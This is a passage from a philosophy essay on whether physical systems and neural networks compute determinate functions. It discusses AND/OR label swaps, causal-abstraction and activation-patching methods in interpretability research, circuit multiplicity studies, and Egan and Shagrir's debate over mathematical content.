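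We can attach the same weights to two different token tables. The first table pairs the four tokens with the numerals 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second pairs them with 1, 2, 4 and 3.

| Typed | Printed with the first table | Printed with the second table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 | 4 |

With the first table, the system gives sums modulo 4. With the second, it gives products modulo 5. The same keystrokes put different shapes on the screen, a physical difference we can describe without saying what any shape means. But to conclude that one system adds and the other multiplies, we have to know which numbers the shapes stand for. In a society that wrote 0, 1, 2 and 3 as "1", "2", "4" and "3", the second system would be the one that added. The token table has moved the problem from the tokens to the numerals, where it also arose for Rescorla's machines R10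 and R13.

We could replace the text with something that doesn't need interpreting. Suppose sensors count the coins in two trays, and the network's output controls how many coins a dispenser releases. With one set of connections, A, B, C and D correspond to 0, 1, 2 and 3 coins, so the dispenser releases 3 coins when the trays hold 1 and 2. With another, they correspond to 1, 2, 4 and 3 coins, so it releases 3 when the trays hold 2 and 4. The number of coins in a tray doesn't depend on what anyone takes it to represent. This is probably the best case for deciding between adding and multiplying without content. We could still label a tray of n coins 2^n, but we would have to ignore how many coins are actually there.

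Someone could also train the network with the first table and then attach the second. Its history would then support addition as its function, while its current use would support multiplication. Fresco considers a similar case, where a surgeon swaps the brain components of the mouse and the hamster. He thinks what the components compute afterwards depends on the roles they take on in their new bodies, and he doesn't assume they would swap functions. Similarly, if people keep using the network to multiply, its history will gradually come to include multiplication.

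The second test is a network whose weights arise by chance rather than training. This is plausible for a single unit. If we choose two weights and a bias at random between −2 and 2, about one threshold unit in 48 will turn on only when both inputs are on. Later units can use this unit exactly as they would use a trained one, and a token table would work just as well with a network built from such units. But the random unit has no training objective. If purposes come only from selection, it has no purpose, and a strictly historical theory implies that it computes nothing while a trained unit with the same weights computes AND.

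Tucker finds it mildly counterintuitive that one of two physical duplicates might compute while the other does not. The semantic view faces the same difficulty if content comes from selection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that teleosemantics seems to give no content to a creature without a history of selection, and calls this arguably a bad result. Piccinini can avoid the problem once someone uses the random unit, because on his view use can give a device a purpose.

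Under a historical theory, the random unit might also acquire a function quickly. Suppose the unit is part of a network when training begins, and training leaves its weights alone because any change would increase the error. If being retained for this reason counts as selection, the unit acquires a function during training without changing.

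## What interpretability methods hold fixed when they name a circuit's function

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, often say that a circuit computes AND, or that it checks whether two items match, without relying on an agreed theory of content or purpose. They propose an algorithm, then change the network's activations and check whether the network responds as it would if it ran that algorithm. These experiments can refute a proposed algorithm, but they all take some interpretations for granted.

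### One intervention, step by step

The main framework for these experiments is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. To compare the two, a researcher needs an alignment map, which assigns a set of activations to each variable of the algorithm (the grouping) and a value to each pattern of those activations (the labelling).

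The hand-built ReLU network from Geiger and colleagues is a convenient example. It has four inputs, and the proposed algorithm has three steps, each an XNOR gate. The variable B₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ match, B₂ is 1 if x₃ and x₄ match, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match.

With inputs of 0 or 1, the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) add up to 0 if the first pair matches and to 1 if it doesn't. Call this sum a, and the corresponding sum for the second pair b. The output is

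y = ReLU(ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − 0.99a − 0.99b).

Geiger and colleagues print the last two weights as positive, but the network gives the right answers only if they are negative. The alignment map uses the same labels as before. B₁ and B₂ are each 1 if their own two units are equal, and C is 1 if y is 0.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces some of its activations with those that a second, source input would cause.

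| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | a, b | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source: 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base, with the source's first two units | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts this result. For the base, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. The intervention changes B₁ to 0, its value for the source, so B₁ and B₂ now match and C should be 1. Neither input gives that output by itself, so the result is good evidence that the first two units carry the outcome of the first comparison. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

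This measure can't detect a swap of labels. Suppose we swap 0 and 1 in the inputs, in B₁ and B₂, and in the output. The three XNOR gates become XOR gates by the rule for duals. The base is now 1, 1, 0, 1, with B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 1. The intervention changes B₁ to 1, so the XOR algorithm predicts that C will be 0, which matches the observed output under the new labels. Every other intervention that confirms one algorithm also confirms the other, because the relabelling changes the predicted and observed outputs in the same way.

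### Counting the readings of a small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the field's standards allow only one explanation of what a network does. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, trained to compute XOR, had two hidden layers of three units each.

They first deleted units and connections in every possible combination, and 85 of the resulting circuits still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed, layer by layer, the logic gates that each unit's activations could fit. The circuits had 535.8 complete interpretations on average, or 45,543 altogether.

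They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for where each might be. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, excluding any contained in a broader mapping. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so perfect accuracy didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where the network implemented it.

The figure of 85 counts circuits that compute one function, whereas 535.8 counts ways to describe the steps inside a single circuit. In all of these descriptions the circuit as a whole computes XOR, because Méloux and colleagues had fixed how to read the inputs and the output.

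When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with various target gates, increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts of interpretations are lower bounds, since the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. Networks trained on more tasks might therefore have fewer possible explanations, but a larger network the researchers trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

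These totals exclude the swap that turns AND into OR. Méloux and colleagues treat relabelling as trivial over-counting, so they always label the larger activations 1. Their interpretations therefore differ only in how they group activations. If each hidden unit could have its own labelling convention, a circuit that used all six would have 2⁶ = 64 versions of each interpretation. Also swapping the labels of the inputs and the output would make the circuit compute XNOR instead of XOR.

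Leaving out the swaps makes sense if the aim is to learn how the network reaches its answer, since two accounts that differ only by a swap describe the same causal steps. But anyone who leaves them out for this reason has already assumed the structural view about labels, so the experiment can't be evidence for that view.

### Any algorithm for the same function

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a broader result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under five assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex.

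1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs cause different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

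The alignment map can work roughly like an enormous lookup table. Each input causes a different pattern of activations, so the map can assign to each pattern the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. An intervention may produce a combination of values that no input produces. At least one pattern of activations leads to each output, so the map can translate that combination into a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

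Their experiments show that a computer can learn such maps in practice. They used a harder version of the task with two pairs, in which each item is a list of four numbers and there are only two possible answers. Using a neural network as a flexible map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on small, untrained networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task called indirect object identification. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do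 the task. In such cases, the alignment map must be supplying much of the ability attributed to the model. The map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that were not in its training data.

Sutter and colleagues use "any algorithm" in a restricted sense. They stipulate that the algorithm's inputs are the network's inputs and that its output is whichever output the network makes most probable. They add this restriction to an earlier definition of causal abstraction. Together with the assumption that the network solves the task, it means that the algorithm must compute the same function from inputs to outputs as the network does. If a suitable network computes AND under the stipulated readings of its inputs and outputs, it implements every algorithm for AND that it has room for, however roundabout, but no algorithm for OR, because OR gives a different output when exactly one input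 is 1.

Shagrir's problem is why we should read the inputs and outputs that way in the first place. If those readings weren't stipulated, an alignment map could swap 0 and 1 everywhere, and the same network would also implement algorithms for OR. Token tables and other outside facts may justify the stipulated readings, but the experiments don't test those readings. The theorem is therefore about the steps between input and output. It makes regrouping indeterminacy look much worse there, but doesn't change the problem of choosing between AND and OR for the whole circuit.

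### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple alignment maps. Most researchers use linear ones, in which each variable corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. One reason is that the next layer of a network can easily use a weighted sum but couldn't use a vast lookup table.

Sutter and colleagues' results give this restriction some support. With the largest Pythia model they tested, an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate both before and throughout training. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if they were detecting something it had learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

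Networks may also store some variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no example in a pretrained large language model, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do this. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss such variables.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one activation in a language model is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and nothing later in the model uses this activation. A second activation controls the verb, which is singular when the activation is negative and plural when it is positive. This second activation is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman".

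A linear map could treat the sum of the two activations as a single variable. The sum is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". To give the first sentence the second sentence's value, the intervention adds 1 to each activation, raising the sum by 2. The second activation goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The map has combined two unrelated activations, which makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

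Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they found this one in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, though they also prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

A more worrying case involves a plausible algorithm. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models add as people do, carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens when they add 27 and 64. With the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues could control a carrying variable of this sort in Llama 3.1 8B, changing the answer from 91 to 81, for example. But when they removed the two dimensions they had used to control it, the model still got 98.8% of its additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing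 two random dimensions also had almost no effect. The model doesn't seem to need the variable, though other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Even if researchers found a way to exclude parasite features, a restriction to linear maps wouldn't determine which label belongs to which group of inputs. If a direction in the network's activity has values near −1 for one group and near 1 for another, a linear map can swap those values by reversing their sign, or leave them unchanged.

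### A permissive account of implementation

Geiger and colleagues think the 2025 theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's arguments about rocks and walls, because it applies even to systems with the right causal structure. They still accept its consequence. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if some translation of the system's variables into new ones makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the system. They are inclined to allow any translation.

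One of their examples shows how much this permits. Suppose a circuit compares the first pair of inputs, and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. It has no component that compares the second pair. But we can define a variable that is 1 exactly when the first comparison and the final answer match, and this variable always equals the result of the missing comparison. Under that translation, the circuit implements the algorithm with three XNOR gates. The translation also requires strange interventions. To set the first comparison to "same" without disturbing the second, an experimenter has to fix one gate's output and rewire another gate so that it responds only to the second pair.

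Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really follow the three-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a judgement about explanation. In their view, the circuit may implement the algorithm even if the algorithm is not a good explanation of what the circuit does. They judge explanations largely by how well they generalize.

Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child has learned the three-step algorithm, we should expect success with a pair of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the algorithm described the ability poorly. By the same standard, the maps that worked only for familiar names explain little about Pythia. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict whether a language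 model will handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Explanations can also help predict how a system will change with further training.

They assume from the start that the inputs and outputs have content. In the child's case, the inputs represent shapes and faces, and the output represents yes or no. Inner states then acquire content from their role. An inner state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent. So in the hand-built network, the two units for the second pair together represent whether two faces have the same expression, provided that the inputs represent those faces.

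The condition about misrepresentation is harder to meet than it looks. If a network follows the three-step algorithm but treats one mismatched pair as a match, we could say that it misrepresents this pair. But an algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and according to that algorithm the response is correct. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may be right to prefer the simpler algorithm, for instance because the wider system treats the response as an error.

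An inner state gets its content from the algorithm the network implements, so using that content to select the algorithm would involve the circularity that Piccinini objects to. Geiger and colleagues consider using an independent theory of content to exclude contrived implementations, citing Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla. They argue that this would require more than interventionism, the view that to explain something causally is to say how one could change it and what would have happened if things had been different. With a permissive implementation, one can already answer every question of this kind about the algorithm, so interventionism gives no reason to exclude it.

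Shagrir could agree, because his argument starts from the explanations scientists give of particular abilities. He doesn't say that content gives experimenters more control over a circuit, and a high voltage closes gripper A whether we call it 1 or 0.

Generalization doesn't give us a reason to prefer one labelling either. Once we swap the labels, the three XOR gates give us the same expectations about arrows, new names and further training as the three XNOR gates. Generalization does help with groupings, because we can reject a cut between activations that separates the familiar inputs correctly but not the new ones.

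When Geiger and colleagues need definite labels for the inputs and outputs, they take them from content, which is where Shagrir says such labels come from. But they assume this to keep the discussion simple, and don't argue that only content could provide the labels.

### Several circuits for one function

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but after finding one they can search for another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the task about Juana and Kristi. It looked for sets of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off, and penalized the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the circuits it found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both did the task perfectly. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two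 circuits.

Chen and colleagues found a circuit with just three connections, and when they ruled out any one of the three, the search still found other good circuits. They attribute this to the number of possible subnetworks, which grows so fast with a model's size that it would be surprising if only one worked.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar at the level of single neurons. One question was a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, but solving it requires first working out that the film's hero is Simba. When he copied the activations of twelve neurons from a question whose answer is Simba into the model's run on the riddle, the model answered "Simba". He tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve, and did the same for other questions and two other models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred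 answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits for the same task often work in the same way. They extracted 75 circuits that five Pythia models used to continue a repeated sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but a circuit from one group generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them.

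Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 on the task with two names. He kept the model and task fixed and varied the search settings, using only those from published work. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the circuits agreed in function hardly more often than chance. The most common result located the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common in its late layers. However, about a third of his circuits had only ten connections, and the functional disagreement was greater among the smallest circuits than overall. His results may therefore reflect how much a search can leave out as much as they reflect how GPT-2 works.

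In all these studies, several circuits compute the same function. The puzzle about gate G is different because it concerns which of several functions a single circuit computes. Even if a model contained only one circuit for a task, we might still be unable to tell whether its parts compute AND or OR.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for unrelated tasks overlap heavily when researchers define them by large components, because they mostly consist of the same blocks of the network. This sounds more like the puzzle about G, since one set of parts serves many purposes. But the parts receive different inputs in different tasks, as a calculator's chip does when it adds and when it multiplies, whereas G's inputs and output are the same whether we say that it computes AND or OR. Conversely, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026)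 reports that circuits for different versions of a single task can overlap little and work badly on each other's examples, so what researchers call one task may involve several mechanisms.

Experiments can still settle many questions about circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied claims such as "some set of at most two components carries the information the task requires", and calculated how many interventions were needed to establish each claim with a given probability of error. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of the 223 claims they tested. They also trained thirty small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or an even number of 1s. All thirty were perfectly accurate, but the smallest sufficient set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These facts about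 the networks don't depend on our choice of labels, because a set of units that carries the answer does so whether we write odd as 1 or as 0.

Sun and Toneva go further and compare algorithms without naming them. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this by making variants of each model and measuring how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. For the task with two names, models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were much more alike (0.73 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1) than models from different families (0.13). This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Linear transformations can reverse signs, so the method doesn't distinguish a unit from its mirror image. It is in effect a practical version of the structural view, and it can show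 that two models do the same thing without naming what they do.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

Some researchers call parts of language models AND or OR, and they need a convention to do so. The convention comes from activation patching, a technique that uses interchange interventions to find which components matter for a behaviour. The technique compares a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt that lacks its cause.

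*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers three components, A, B and C, where C depends on the other two. Suppose that C has its clean activation only if A and B both do.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean |
| clean | corrupted | corrupted |
| corrupted | clean | corrupted |
| corrupted | corrupted | corrupted |

If clean counts as 1, this is an AND gate. Noising means running the clean prompt and corrupting one component at a time. It finds both A and B, because corrupting either one changes C. Denoising means running the corrupted prompt and restoring one component at a time. It misses both, because restoring only one does not change C. For an OR gate, denoising finds both and noising misses both.

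*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) builds a theory of circuits on this contrast. It breaks circuits down into AND gates, OR gates and adders, and shows that the smallest set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour contains every connection into the AND gates and adders but only one into each OR gate. One function can therefore have several circuits. For example, if a circuit has three OR gates with two incoming connections each, there are 2³ = 8 equally small sets.

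Whether three components form an OR gate depends on which prompt is called clean. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the convention that all gates start in state 1 for noising, so 1 is the state a component has on the clean prompt. If the two prompts exchange roles, "clean" and "corrupted" swap throughout the table. C is then clean if A or B is clean, so the same three components form an OR gate. Noising and denoising also swap, and the researcher finds the same components as before under different names.

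The choice of prompt is often sensible, because the researcher wants to explain a particular behaviour and the clean prompt produces it. This choice resembles the rule that assigned 1 to whichever voltage closes the gripper. In some experiments, though, the prompts differ only in which of two names is the correct answer. The model does the task equally well on both, and the researcher could have started from either.

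## Whether Egan's account survives the challenge

Egan treats specific content as a gloss partly because the facts don't single out one content for each state, as her frog example is meant to show. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Marco Facchin applies the same test to mathematical content and thinks it fails. He argues that if the function a circuit computes belongs to the theory proper, the numbers or truth values its states stand for must be determinate, and something other than meaning must determine them.

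### Adding presidents

Facchin imagines a device that adds two numbers from 1 to 9. We can instead label its states with American presidents, in the order they held office. The sum 7 + 9 = 16 then becomes a combination of Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, that gives Lincoln, the sixteenth. Every other sum has a counterpart, up to 9 + 9 = 18, which gives Grant. Both readings group the device's states in the same way, so they differ only in their labels.

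According to Shagrir, Egan answers in her 2025 book that deviant readings like this explain nothing. She holds that mathematical content is meant to characterize the causal organization behind a cognitive ability, and that mentioning Lincoln could not explain how a child does sums.

But the presidential reading fits the device's causal organization exactly as well as the numerical one, because every step on one reading matches a step on the other. We already understand addition, whereas we can find out what Jackson and Harrison give only by adding seven and nine. The presidential reading is therefore useless because of what we understand, not because of how the device works. Egan treats specific content as a gloss for a similar reason.

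Facchin also points out that content can remain undetermined even when the function is fixed. An inverter computes NOT whichever voltage counts as true, so knowing its function doesn't tell us whether a high voltage stands for true or false. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, calls mathematical content "a trivial consequence" of describing a system as computing a function. The description does imply that the inverter's input stands for some truth value, but not which one. This seems to matter little, though, because an inverter that breaks and gives a high output for a high input miscomputes on either labelling.

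Facchin's other worry is that Egan's account is circular. She says that a device computes a function because its states represent the function's arguments and values. But the states seem to represent them only because we can interpret the device as computing the function. The philosopher Robert Cummins would avoid the circle by explaining computation before representation. Facchin replies that we would need an account of computation that picks out one function without relying on mathematical content, and he considers three kinds.

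Some accounts of computation require content. If that content is specific, it is no longer a gloss, and if it is mathematical, the circularity returns. Other accounts require only a mapping from physical states to computational ones. We can treat any object as a machine with a single state that it never leaves, so these accounts apply to everything, and everything would represent something. Mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's exclude most objects, but according to Facchin they still don't settle whether a circuit is an AND gate or an OR gate.

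In her recent remarks, Egan puts computation first, which does remove the circle. In the comments under the Brains Blog's *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, she asks Michael Kirchhoff what more there could be to computing a function than having a causal organization that we can interpret as computing it. Kirchhoff, who argues that mathematical models of the brain are too idealized to be literally true, answers that it must also be true that the system computes that function. This further condition matters because, by Egan's test, gate G literally computes both AND and OR.

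### One gate and two robot arms

Shagrir's contribution to the Brains Blog's January 2026 *Symposium* on Egan's book describes a gate S for which neither reading is deviant. S is the mirror image of gate G, so its output is low (under 5 volts) only when both its inputs are low, and otherwise high (between 5 and 10 volts).

S connects a robot arm to two pressure sensors on the arm's grasping surface. In the first wiring, a sensor sends a high voltage when it detects pressure, and a high output from S moves the arm.

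| Pressure on left | Pressure on right | Left input | Right input | Output | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | low | low | low | still |
| no | yes | low | high | high | moves |
| yes | no | high | low | high | moves |
| yes | yes | high | high | high | moves |

In the second wiring, a sensor sends a low voltage when it feels pressure, and a low output moves the arm.

| Pressure on left | Pressure on right | Left input | Right input | Output | Arm |
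|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | high | high | high | still |
| no | yes | high | low | high | still |
| yes | no | low | high | high | still |
| yes | yes | low | low | low | moves |

The first arm moves if there is pressure on at least one side, and the second only if there is pressure on both. Shagrir says we would explain the first arm's movement by taking S to compute OR, with high as 1, and the second arm's by taking S to compute AND, with low as 1. Egan's answer to Facchin doesn't cover this case. Each reading explains something, and both describe the same causal organization.

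Shagrir agrees with Egan that computational theories mention mathematical content and leave out specific content, but he thinks specific content determines which function a theory has to mention. In each arm, the voltages that represent pressure are the ones that count as 1.

This leaves Egan with a dilemma. If specific content selects the function, and specific content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss, but she wants to be a realist about computation. She could say instead that computational theories don't distinguish OR from AND. But OR and AND differ in mathematical content, so mathematical content would then be a gloss too, and she says it belongs to the theory proper. Shagrir concludes only that Egan has yet to deal with the problem.

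### Egan's reply

In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says the two cases differ in how S responds to the voltages it receives. In the first, according to her, S receives high voltages, and stimulating one sensor is enough to move the arm. In the second, S receives low voltages, and both sensors have to be stimulated.

Egan argues that how S reacts to given inputs is an internal fact, which depends on S's causal organization. She adds that the external facts that matter are causal too, because they concern how voltages affect behaviour rather than what represents what. These external facts may support a gloss on which S's states represent pressure, but the gloss neither explains what the device does nor fixes its computational identity. Egan accepts that we can interpret S as an OR gate under some input voltages and as an AND gate under others. She concludes that once we have specified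 how it behaves under each, "there is nothing indeterminate about S's computational description".

Egan is right that we can explain the difference between the arms without mentioning meaning. Pressure raises the voltage in one arm and lowers it in the other, and the motors respond to opposite outputs. But these differences are in the sensors and motors. The two tables contain the same four combinations of voltages in opposite orders, so S responds the same way in both arms.

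In the first arm, S receives low voltages as well as high ones, since both its inputs are low when nothing touches the sensors. If it received only high voltages, we couldn't interpret it as an OR gate, because two high inputs make up only one row of a truth table, and AND and OR agree on that row if high is 1.

The physical table of S lists how S behaves under every combination of voltages. Once we have this table, there is nothing further to measure in the gate. Egan's conclusion is true of the table, but not of the choice between AND and OR, because the table fits both.

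### What the wiring settles

Perhaps the wiring makes S an OR gate in one arm and an AND gate in the other. To test this, we can build the second arm from the same sensors and motor as the first. The sensors then send a high voltage under pressure and the motor runs on a high voltage, so we add an inverter to each of S's three wires. If p is pressure on the left and q is pressure on the right, the arm moves when

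NOT (NOT p OR NOT q),

which is equivalent to p AND q. On this description, the second arm as a whole computes AND, but the gate inside it computes OR, just as it does in the first arm. We could equally call the gate an AND gate in both arms and build the first arm by adding inverters to the second. The first arm would then move when NOT (NOT p AND NOT q), which is equivalent to p OR q.

So the wiring determines how each arm responds to pressure, but it doesn't determine which function S computes unless we add a rule, such as that 1 is whichever voltage pressure produces. This rule mentions only causes, as Egan would want, but it is about the sensors, and no description of how S responds to voltages includes it.

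The same exercise weakens Shagrir's claim that only OR explains the first arm. If low is 1, S computes AND, and the arm stays still exactly when there is no pressure on the left AND no pressure on the right. This is equivalent to saying that the arm moves exactly when there is pressure on at least one side. OR seems more natural because we asked why the arm moves, not why it stays still.

Shagrir can answer that moving is the ability we want to explain, and that a good explanation should describe it directly. That gives us a reason to prefer one wording when we explain movement, but it doesn't show that the gate has a property in the first arm that it lacks in the second.

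Egan therefore needs to add to her reply. She could say that the computation is only the structure the two readings share, that the gate's surroundings help fix its function, or that the function depends on what we want to explain.

### Keeping only the structure

If Egan treats AND and OR as two descriptions of a single computation, as the structural view does, she can still be a realist about vehicles. She told Kirchhoff that the reality of the vehicles is a separate issue from the status of content, including mathematical content. She can also keep her claim that computation is independent of the environment, since S has the same structure whether it is in either arm or in neither.

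The challenge creates a problem for Egan's account of mathematical content. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan (2018) says that if a mechanism computed a different mathematical function, "it would be a different computational mechanism". AND and OR are different mathematical functions, so she would have to either limit this claim to functions that no relabelling can turn into each other or accept that S contains two computational mechanisms in the same piece of matter.

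Limiting the claim would suit much of what Egan says elsewhere. Orlandi reports that the book compares describing a system mathematically with measuring it. The numbers we assign to temperatures capture real relations among them, but an object at 20°C doesn't contain the number 20, and we could also call its temperature 68°F. If one object is warmer than another, that is true on both scales. But 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as warm" describes the scale and not the objects. If the comparison holds, the difference between AND and OR looks like a difference between scales.

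Orlandi doubts that a mapping of this sort deserves to be called content. If Egan keeps only the structure, she has little reason to insist on the word. Her scientific claims would then be weaker than they seem, but not empty. A neuroscientist who claimed that some cells add two inputs could no longer mean addition rather than multiplication of relabelled quantities. But the claim would still be false if the cells' output matched the larger input. When both inputs to such cells have the same value, the output has that value too, however we label the states, as long as every wire uses the same labels, whereas for an adder this is true only when both inputs are zero.

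Shagrir would say this concedes half of his dilemma, because the particular function is now a gloss. That seems correct but less damaging than he suggests. A theory that attributes OR to the circuit can still explain the first arm, as long as we understand that attributing AND with the opposite labels would explain it equally well.

Another problem is that Shagrir's gates with three voltage ranges still have several structures. Egan would have to accept all of them as real or find a reason to prefer one.

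### Letting the surroundings count

Egan's reply to Shagrir fits better with the idea that a gate's wide function helps determine what it computes. S would compute OR in the first arm and AND in the second because of what the sensors and motor in each arm do. Egan could say this without mentioning what any voltage represents. Which function S computes would then be a fact about the arms, so she could remain a realist about it.

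But she would lose much of the independence from the environment that she claims for computation. She says that the function, the algorithm and the vehicles by themselves describe the device in any environment, including one where it contributes to no cognitive ability. If the sensors help determine whether S computes OR or AND, then the function depends on facts about the surroundings, which she assigns to the theory's ecological component, and S would compute neither function if it were sitting in a drawer.

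This problem is hard to see in Egan's usual examples. If a creature's retina were less active in brighter light, we could compensate by letting less activity stand for higher numbers. The simplest way is to reverse the sign of every label. Marr's edge filter would still compute the same function, because reversing the signs of all its inputs reverses the sign of its output. The same is true of vector subtraction and ordinary addition, since (−2) + (−3) = −5 is still a correct sum. But reversing the labels of an OR gate turns it into an AND gate, so a change in the sensors that wouldn't affect which functions Egan's examples compute can change what S computes.

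Egan also argues that a filter taken from an eye and put into an ear would remain the same computational mechanism. Orlandi objects that this is an open question, and compares the filter to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge. If a component's surroundings help determine which function it computes, Egan cannot infer that a swap leaves the function unchanged just because the two components are physically identical. She would have to examine the wiring first.

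Egan could weaken the challenge by applying the idea only to whole systems. The first arm, including its sensors and motor, would then have a definite way of turning pressure into movement, whatever room it was in, while S would have only a structure. But a theory of vision usually assigns functions to parts of the visual system, and Egan's account is meant to cover those.

### Letting the explanation decide

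Egan already uses a third solution for specific content. In the case of the frog, she writes that "explanatory focus resolves indeterminacy". She could say the same about S, which would then compute OR relative to one explanation and AND relative to another.

Curtis-Trudel (2022) defends a position of this kind in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*. On this view, the two readings of S don't conflict, because they belong to different labelling schemes.

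Shagrir suspects that such views are not realist enough for Egan. But being relative doesn't by itself make something unreal. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are real and measurable. Similarly, once we have chosen a scheme for S, we can test whether its voltages fit OR, and the causal organization would remain as real as before.

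But Egan couldn't then treat the two kinds of content so differently. In her reply to Mace and Roskies, she says that she classes specific content as a gloss because objective facts don't fully determine it, and theorists' goals have to supply the rest. If theorists' goals are also needed to settle whether S computes AND or OR, the same reasoning makes mathematical content a gloss. She comes close to accepting this in the summary of her book, where she says that all attributions of content have a pragmatic rationale. She can't use causal organization to decide between the functions, because S's causal organization doesn't favour either.

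Egan's account also loses generality if what we want to explain determines which function S computes. Egan (2018) says that the mathematical description of a mechanism leaves out both its environment and the ability that the theory is meant to explain. If we call S an OR gate because we want to explain why the first arm moves, the description depends on that ability. Theorists who studied the second arm would describe the same gate differently, and they would need to compare labels before noticing that they were studying the same thing.

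The structural solution requires Egan to give up the least. She would drop a claim about mathematical content that her comparison with measurement had already weakened, and keep the parts of her account that she argues for at greatest length. She also couldn't answer Shagrir by saying that S computes OR in one arm and AND in the other.

### How scientists find vehicles

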